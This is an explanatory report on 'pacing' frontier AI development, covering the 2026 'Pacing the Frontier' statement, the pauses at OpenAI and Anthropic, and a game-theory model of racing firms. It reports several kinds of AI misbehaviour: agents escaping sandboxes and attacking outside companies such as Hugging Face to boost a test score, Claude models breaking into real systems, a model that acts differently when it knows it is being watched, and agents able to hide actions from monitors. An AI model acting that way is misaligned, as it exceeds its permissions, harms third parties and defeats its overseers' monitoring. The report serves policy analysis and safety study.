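# Coordinated and Unilateral Pacing of AI: How Restraint Between Companies and States Could Last

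## What pacing is and why its supporters want rivals to slow together

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced models gain new capabilities, without necessarily halting their development. The aim is to let alignment research (which tries to make models do what their developers intend), security at the companies that train them, and government oversight catch up. The term spread in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier".

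The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Pacing is unilateral when one company or country slows without any commitment from its rivals. It is coordinated when several rivals slow, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. Most prominent supporters want coordinated pacing. They argue that a developer that slows alone mostly gives up its place to a less careful one.

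### How pacing differs from a pause, a ban and a delayed release

Pacing need not stop any work, whereas a pause stops some class of work for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they do, while training and technical progress continue. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In practice, pacing and pausing can overlap, since a company can slow down by a month by pausing a training run for that long. Some supporters also want stronger measures to be available. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed the July statement with a comment that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even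 an indefinite ban.

A ban forbids a kind of system outright, usually until certain conditions hold, whereas pacing concerns how fast AI is developed and leaves open which systems are eventually built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

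Delayed release is the easiest of the three to mistake for pacing. A developer finishes a model and withholds it from some or all of the public, but can still use it in-house. If the withheld model helps build the next one, the frontier may move as fast as before. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay and then remarked that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be delayed release. The staggered rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 was also delayed release. US officials forced the rollout on the company, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it split access to the model into restricted tiers. Brandon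 Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the July statement that rules covering only public models could "slow access without slowing the frontier".

Slowing frontier AI development need not take anything away from users. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

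Even so, "pacing" is a loose term. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, use it more narrowly to mean slowing progress toward the full automation of AI research. They worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The July signatories likewise wrote of pacing "automated AI development". On Schneider, Lambert and Sun's podcast *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A speed limit is of little use until the parties agree on how to measure speed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks, from outside, just like one where a model is answering questions about recipes.

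### Three levels and four stages

Rivals and governments can organise a slowdown at three levels. Within a single company, management decides how fast to train and how much to spend on safety, and needs no rival's consent. Between companies under one legal system, competitors can agree on common limits or a legislature can impose them, and courts can punish a breach. Agreements between rivals to hold back are, however, suspect under competition law. Between states, no court has power over both sides, so each needs verification (a means of checking that the other is keeping its commitment) and a response of its own if it finds a breach.

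*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, addresses all three levels. He expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety bars, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. His colleague Alex Zhao thinks American labs could coordinate without much trouble and that an arms race with China is the far larger danger.

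An arrangement between rivals can also be divided by time, into four stages. In preparation the parties build the tools for measuring and checking, and settle terms. At entry they actually slow down. Maintained restraint lasts as long as the terms require, and at exit the parties loosen the limits or lift them. Each stage has its own temptation to defect, that is, to break the shared commitment, openly or in secret, for an advantage:

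- During preparation a party gains by sprinting, because it may get to keep whatever lead it holds when the limits begin.
- At entry it gains by letting the others brake first.
- While restraint lasts, a secret project pays better the more faithfully everyone else holds still.
- Near the exit, whoever leaves early with computing power and methods saved up for the day can jump ahead.

These four stages organize the material here, but sources divide the process differently. Amodei describes three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order. He separately describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

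### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

People proposed pacing AI before the term came into use. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

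Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, because researchers would have had little use for the extra months. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models do show the failures researchers need to study, so the extra time would now be worth having.

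A fixed six-month pause was also crude because its timing did not depend on what developers found in their models. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers written after those first calls for a moratorium, instead ties pauses to the results of evaluations, the tests that developers run to find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

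By 2026 AI companies themselves were discussing pacing. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed at the same time that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they did it to get a better score on the test.

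"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that time, so in the terms used above, the request is entirely about preparation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post that prints the full text, thezvi thinks so many people could sign because they could support preparing the tools while disagreeing about whether or when anyone should use them.

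The signatories based their request on the claim that competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow the acceleration unilaterally, and that the world lacks the means to slow it together.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August. Among those named are Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its wording. A count that thezvi reproduces, using headcounts from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of staff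 at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The list is good evidence that senior researchers are alarmed, but weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole.

The 70 comments that signatories left show that signing did not mean agreeing, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a researched plan than a reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be excessive. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing heavy-handed and possibly never necessary, and warns against arbitrary thresholds that stifle innovation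 while missing the real risk. Lauren Deason, also at Meta, wants much more clarity about what the ability to pace means.

Other reservations concern power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and distrusts what governments might do with AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, objects that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. His comment is mostly a strict version of the statement's central claim, since he would accept restraint only if it also binds rivals.

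Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks by contrast that the signatories understated the danger. He agrees with them that capabilities could outrun human control, but he sees no use in "security measures" once recursive self-improvement has begun in earnest.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

The July signatories left open whether the time to slow had come. In September Amodei wrote that it had, and gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because models were increasingly doing this, and that if unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

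The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei grants that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about the same misalignment in more capable agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast. His observation that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, is a stronger reason to think the problem extends beyond OpenAI.

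He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan for getting that time has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what they would get at Anthropic: desks, badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams.
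2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Amodei values the first step because it lets others check later promises, though it slows nothing by itself. He compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. By November the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei had added an outline for US legislation.

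He is guarded about the third step. According to The Indian Express, he would begin with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. An agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later, but he considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. He also says that American companies should not slow down while Chinese labs remain free to advance, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the American lead grows over the next three to five years and leaves room to negotiate. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in this plan, which has the United States slowing down and pulling further ahead at the same time. Both can happen only if the export controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States.

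### How strong is the case against slowing alone?

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Rodriguez explains that while one company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. She also notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's caution can depend on its rivals. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing is likely the only kind of mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe.

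The argument also gives the companies that make it an excuse for not slowing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to list its shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Competition still leaves room for some unilateral steps. In thezvi's view, the labs underinvest in safety so badly that moving people and money into it would serve each company's own interest, even if raw capabilities then grew a little more slowly. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads because recruits and customers reward it. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those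 companies then take much more interest in it. Copying a rival's safety practice usually requires much less sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so this mechanism may spread the use of evaluators without getting companies to slow down.

Two questions remain for the cases. How much can a company or country achieve by slowing alone before its rivals' progress cancels the benefit? And if rivals agree to slow together, what would make each of them comply, from preparation to exit, when it could gain by breaking the agreement?

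## Pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made on their own in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their own work in the second half of 2026, without any promise that a rival would do the same. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which normally follows, the developer sets the model tasks and uses feedback on the results to improve its behaviour. A company can halt one stage and continue the other, or halt both and keep researching better methods. A "training pause" may therefore be a small inconvenience to the company, or it may make the company fall behind its rivals.

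### OpenAI in August and September

The attack on Hugging Face led to OpenAI's first pause. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could restart. On 7 August it also found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which was a further reason for caution.

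OpenAI announced its response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers isolated the research environments more strictly, tried to break into them, and monitored more of what models did there. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

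Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout, and OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The other costs look larger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

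OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and its August announcement did not name who made that decision. It released Astra in September. 80,000 Hours (2026), the careers charity whose podcast Rodriguez hosts, reports that Astra detected it was being tested in about half of its safety tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. The August pause therefore improved containment and monitoring but did not establish whether the model itself would behave safely.

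The September pause was shorter and broader. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause has ended. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (A wire report in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but counting back 11 days gives 20 September, the date that the Press Trust of India reported.)

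OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Agents exploited configuration mistakes and previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes (isolated test environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and restarted.

OpenAI told the public on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced models, had described weaknesses they found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every flaw that affected its production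 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This delayed the release but did not in itself slow development.

### Anthropic's summer pause and its November measures

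Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed its own pause. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it halted hacking evaluations run by outside parties and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

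Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards work, and had product teams stop developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. This requirement was the closest any of the 2026 pauses came to an exit condition set in advance, though Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them.

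On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further measures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, notes that Amodei calls them experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. Four of them slow something down:

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research and development | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work |
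| 14-day waiting period | Use of each new model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model | 14 days after the model's training |
| Hold on general releases | New frontier models that miss its safety standards | Sale of models already on the market | When its tools for detecting misuse improve |
| Limit on internal use | Full deployment of one advanced model inside the company | Limited use of that model | After more testing and better monitoring |

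The pretraining delay made headlines. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei concedes in his notes that the smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

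The hold on releases was fairly narrow, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the hold, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. An earlier hold probably set the company back more. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held back the first Mythos model for four months, from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

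### How much time the November measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks his group's model slightly understates the delay.

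The two men are measuring different delays. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run. Lifland asks how much later the world reaches a given level of capability, which also depends on the research that continues in the meantime. If Anthropic's researchers find better training methods during those six weeks, the run that starts in January can use them and recover much of the lost time.

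The 14-day waiting period does more on his estimates, because it applies again with each new frontier model and interrupts the process by which models help build their successors. Lifland uses two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher performs AI research at the level of the best humans and can fully automate it. The 14-day rule delays this milestone by a median of about 2 weeks.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Here the median delay is about 4 weeks.

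These figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland also estimates the effect of the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, assuming that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls that assumption generous. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so if the 14-day figures rest on the same assumption, they are probably too high. He warns that the results for the longer wait are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions, and the 14-day figures are unlikely to be more certain.

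The rule seems to add little delay even under generous assumptions. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. In September, he compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

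These measures also have purposes other than delay. If Anthropic secures its weights in those six weeks, thieves may be unable to steal a model they otherwise could have, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't include that benefit.

### What rivals did in the meantime

No rival stopped when another company paused. OpenAI slowed in August while Meta pressed on, a contrast PYMNTS drew in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause and ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. The count of four comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that is a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals.

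None of this shows that a pause helped a rival, because work on a release begins long before the release itself. The pauses were also too short to test the fear that a company that slows down will fall behind. OpenAI lost weeks and was still at the frontier afterwards.

That may become less true as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours explains that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. But a competitor whose AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, might do several months' worth of research in that month and be working even faster by the end of it. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If this reasoning is right, a company that pauses alone loses the least ground now, when the models are least dangerous, and would lose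 more as the reasons to pause grow stronger.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Both companies had already written this worry into their safety policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

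Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview that Futurism quotes that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rewritten policy therefore separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it thinks it can achieve alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". He regrets the loss because he thinks the older, softly binding promises had been good for safety.

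OpenAI's 2025 clause instead allows it to relax its requirements depending on what a competitor releases, whether or not OpenAI is ahead. Such clauses come from the worry that a careful developer will only lose its place to a careless one. But if every developer adopts one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest.

Both companies have since taken firmer positions. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop development of any system that it could not sufficiently safeguard, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Anthropic's November delay goes further, since nine months earlier its chief science officer had seen little point in stopping alone. But a company can easily reverse a voluntary delay. The February policy lets Anthropic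 choose whether to slow down, so it could decide next time that its lead is too short.

### The case for going first

Amodei defends acting alone as part of the race to the top, in which other companies come to copy a careful one. He admits that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. In reply, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's lead draws others into two races at once, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. By Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, which makes the lead harder to justify on safety grounds.

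So far, there is better evidence of the companies copying each other's safety practices than of their copying each other's slowdowns. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to take in embedded evaluators. The two companies' summer pauses came close together, but each was responding to break-ins by its own models, so neither was necessarily following the other's example. On the day Amodei announced the 14-day rule, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but set no number or date. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully, and Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea.

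A better argument for the 14-day rule is that it lets Anthropic practise waiting. Lifland, who wants much longer waiting periods, welcomes the experiment partly for this reason. It would be useful to learn which uses of a new model count as capabilities research, and what a team does during the two weeks, before a law requires every company to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older safeguards from other fields and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the first step they recommend to AI companies is less demanding than a pause. They ask each company to publish who can stop a training run and who is accountable for letting it go ahead.

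Going first also makes a company more credible when it asks for limits on the pace of AI development. Amodei presents the November measures as showing that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants Congress to pass. Gizmodo is more cynical and argues that calls for a slowdown make companies look like champions of safety without obliging them to do much.

### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful critique, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes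 that Anthropic moved something.

The 14-day rule has no such backing. Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research, though the same experiment can often serve both. It has not said that anyone will log which jobs used a new model during the two weeks, or publish the log. Embedded evaluators could in principle check how the model was used.

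METR has shown that outsiders given inside access can learn something about a company's pace. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This estimate is better evidence than any announcement, and it suggests that development had sped up a good deal before the November measures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

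Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A rival cannot easily respond to a pause that it learns about afterwards and cannot confirm.

### Investors and compute contracts

Financial pressure that a company's leaders cannot fully control makes a long pause harder to sustain. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. A company that has promised to buy that much computing power needs revenue from better models to pay for it. They argue that this capital is a bet on speed and will keep the companies from slowing down.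 In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and it warned buyers in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is poor evidence of how investors judged the decision, particularly as MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy. Shareholders may also have taken into account that Anthropic was still selling the models it had released three weeks before. The delays of 2026 provide little evidence of how shareholders would react if Anthropic gave up a year of progress while Google kept releasing models.

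## A model of two firms that can race or slow down

No rival slowed down when OpenAI or Anthropic paused in 2026, but neither company had given its rivals much reason to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), of MIT and Columbia, use a mathematical model to work out what such a reason could be. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them. They find that this depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The firms race when the danger is slight and can hold back when it is great enough. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

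### Speed, profit and danger

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability, while a firm that runs at half speed for the same time gains one unit. The frontier, A, is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold, X, is the highest capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

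The danger depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, D = A − X. While D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above that, disaster arrives at a hazard rate

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ is a jump in risk at the threshold and φ is the part that can grow with distance. A hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at 0.9, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

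Until disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and afterwards both firms earn nothing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Each firm wants the largest expected total,

V₁ = ∫ e^(−rt) · S(t) · e^(αA₁ − βA₂) dt,

where r is the rate at which it discounts later profits and S(t) is the chance that disaster has not struck by time t. Pacing here means moving at exactly speed g, which keeps the frontier on the threshold and the risk at zero.

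An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh mostly use two stricter versions. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the plans must meet this condition after every possible history, so a firm cannot rely on a threat that it would not want to carry out. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the firms must also base their choices only on current capabilities and the current threshold.

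### When racing, pacing or both are stable

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If both slow from full speed to g, each loses α(1 − g) of profit growth from its own progress but avoids β(1 − g) of harm from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing loses the full α(1 − g).

What it gets in return is less danger. Fudenberg and Koh condense the danger of a race into one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. Comparing this number with the two costs gives three cases:

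| Effective hazard | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not |
| Between the two costs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing is not |

In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they face no dilemma. The public may still want them to slow down, but a promise between the firms would not help, because neither wants the slowdown the other would be promising.

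Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in time units that have no calendar meaning. When the firms are tied at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of starting profit and joint racing about 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader then gets 0.3396. Racing at once would give it 0.3448, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to make it race.

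Above the upper cost, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. So even a company that cares only about profit can gain by slowing alone, if the company itself believes the race is dangerous enough.

Greater danger, more patient firms and faster progress on safety all favour pacing. Faster safety work brings the slower speed, g, closer to the full speed of 1, so firms give up less by slowing down. But if risk rises gently enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

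A pause is also only worthwhile if safety can catch up soon. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values from the example, two tied firms that have raced past the threshold will both pause if they have been above it for less than about 0.12 units of time. After that they race forever, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting for safety to catch up. A pacing arrangement that both firms would have kept if it had started early can therefore become worthless to them if they race while preparing for it.

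### Threats, and the limits on disaster

Firms that remember past moves can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either one departs from the pacing path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this strategy sustains pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every point along the path. The threat is credible because, when the hazard stays within that limit, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

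Memory also lets the two firms cooperate by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. For some values in the middle range, both earn strictly more this way than they would by pacing. Each turn of racing is risky, so an arrangement that suits both firms may not be safe for anyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive two results that cover every subgame-perfect equilibrium. When the effective hazard is below the lower cost and the firms discount the future steeply enough, the only outcome from a tie on the threshold is that both race forever. Under different conditions (r above α, and g above one half), they put a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any date t:

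Pr(disaster by t) ≤ 1 − e^(−Λ̄(t)).

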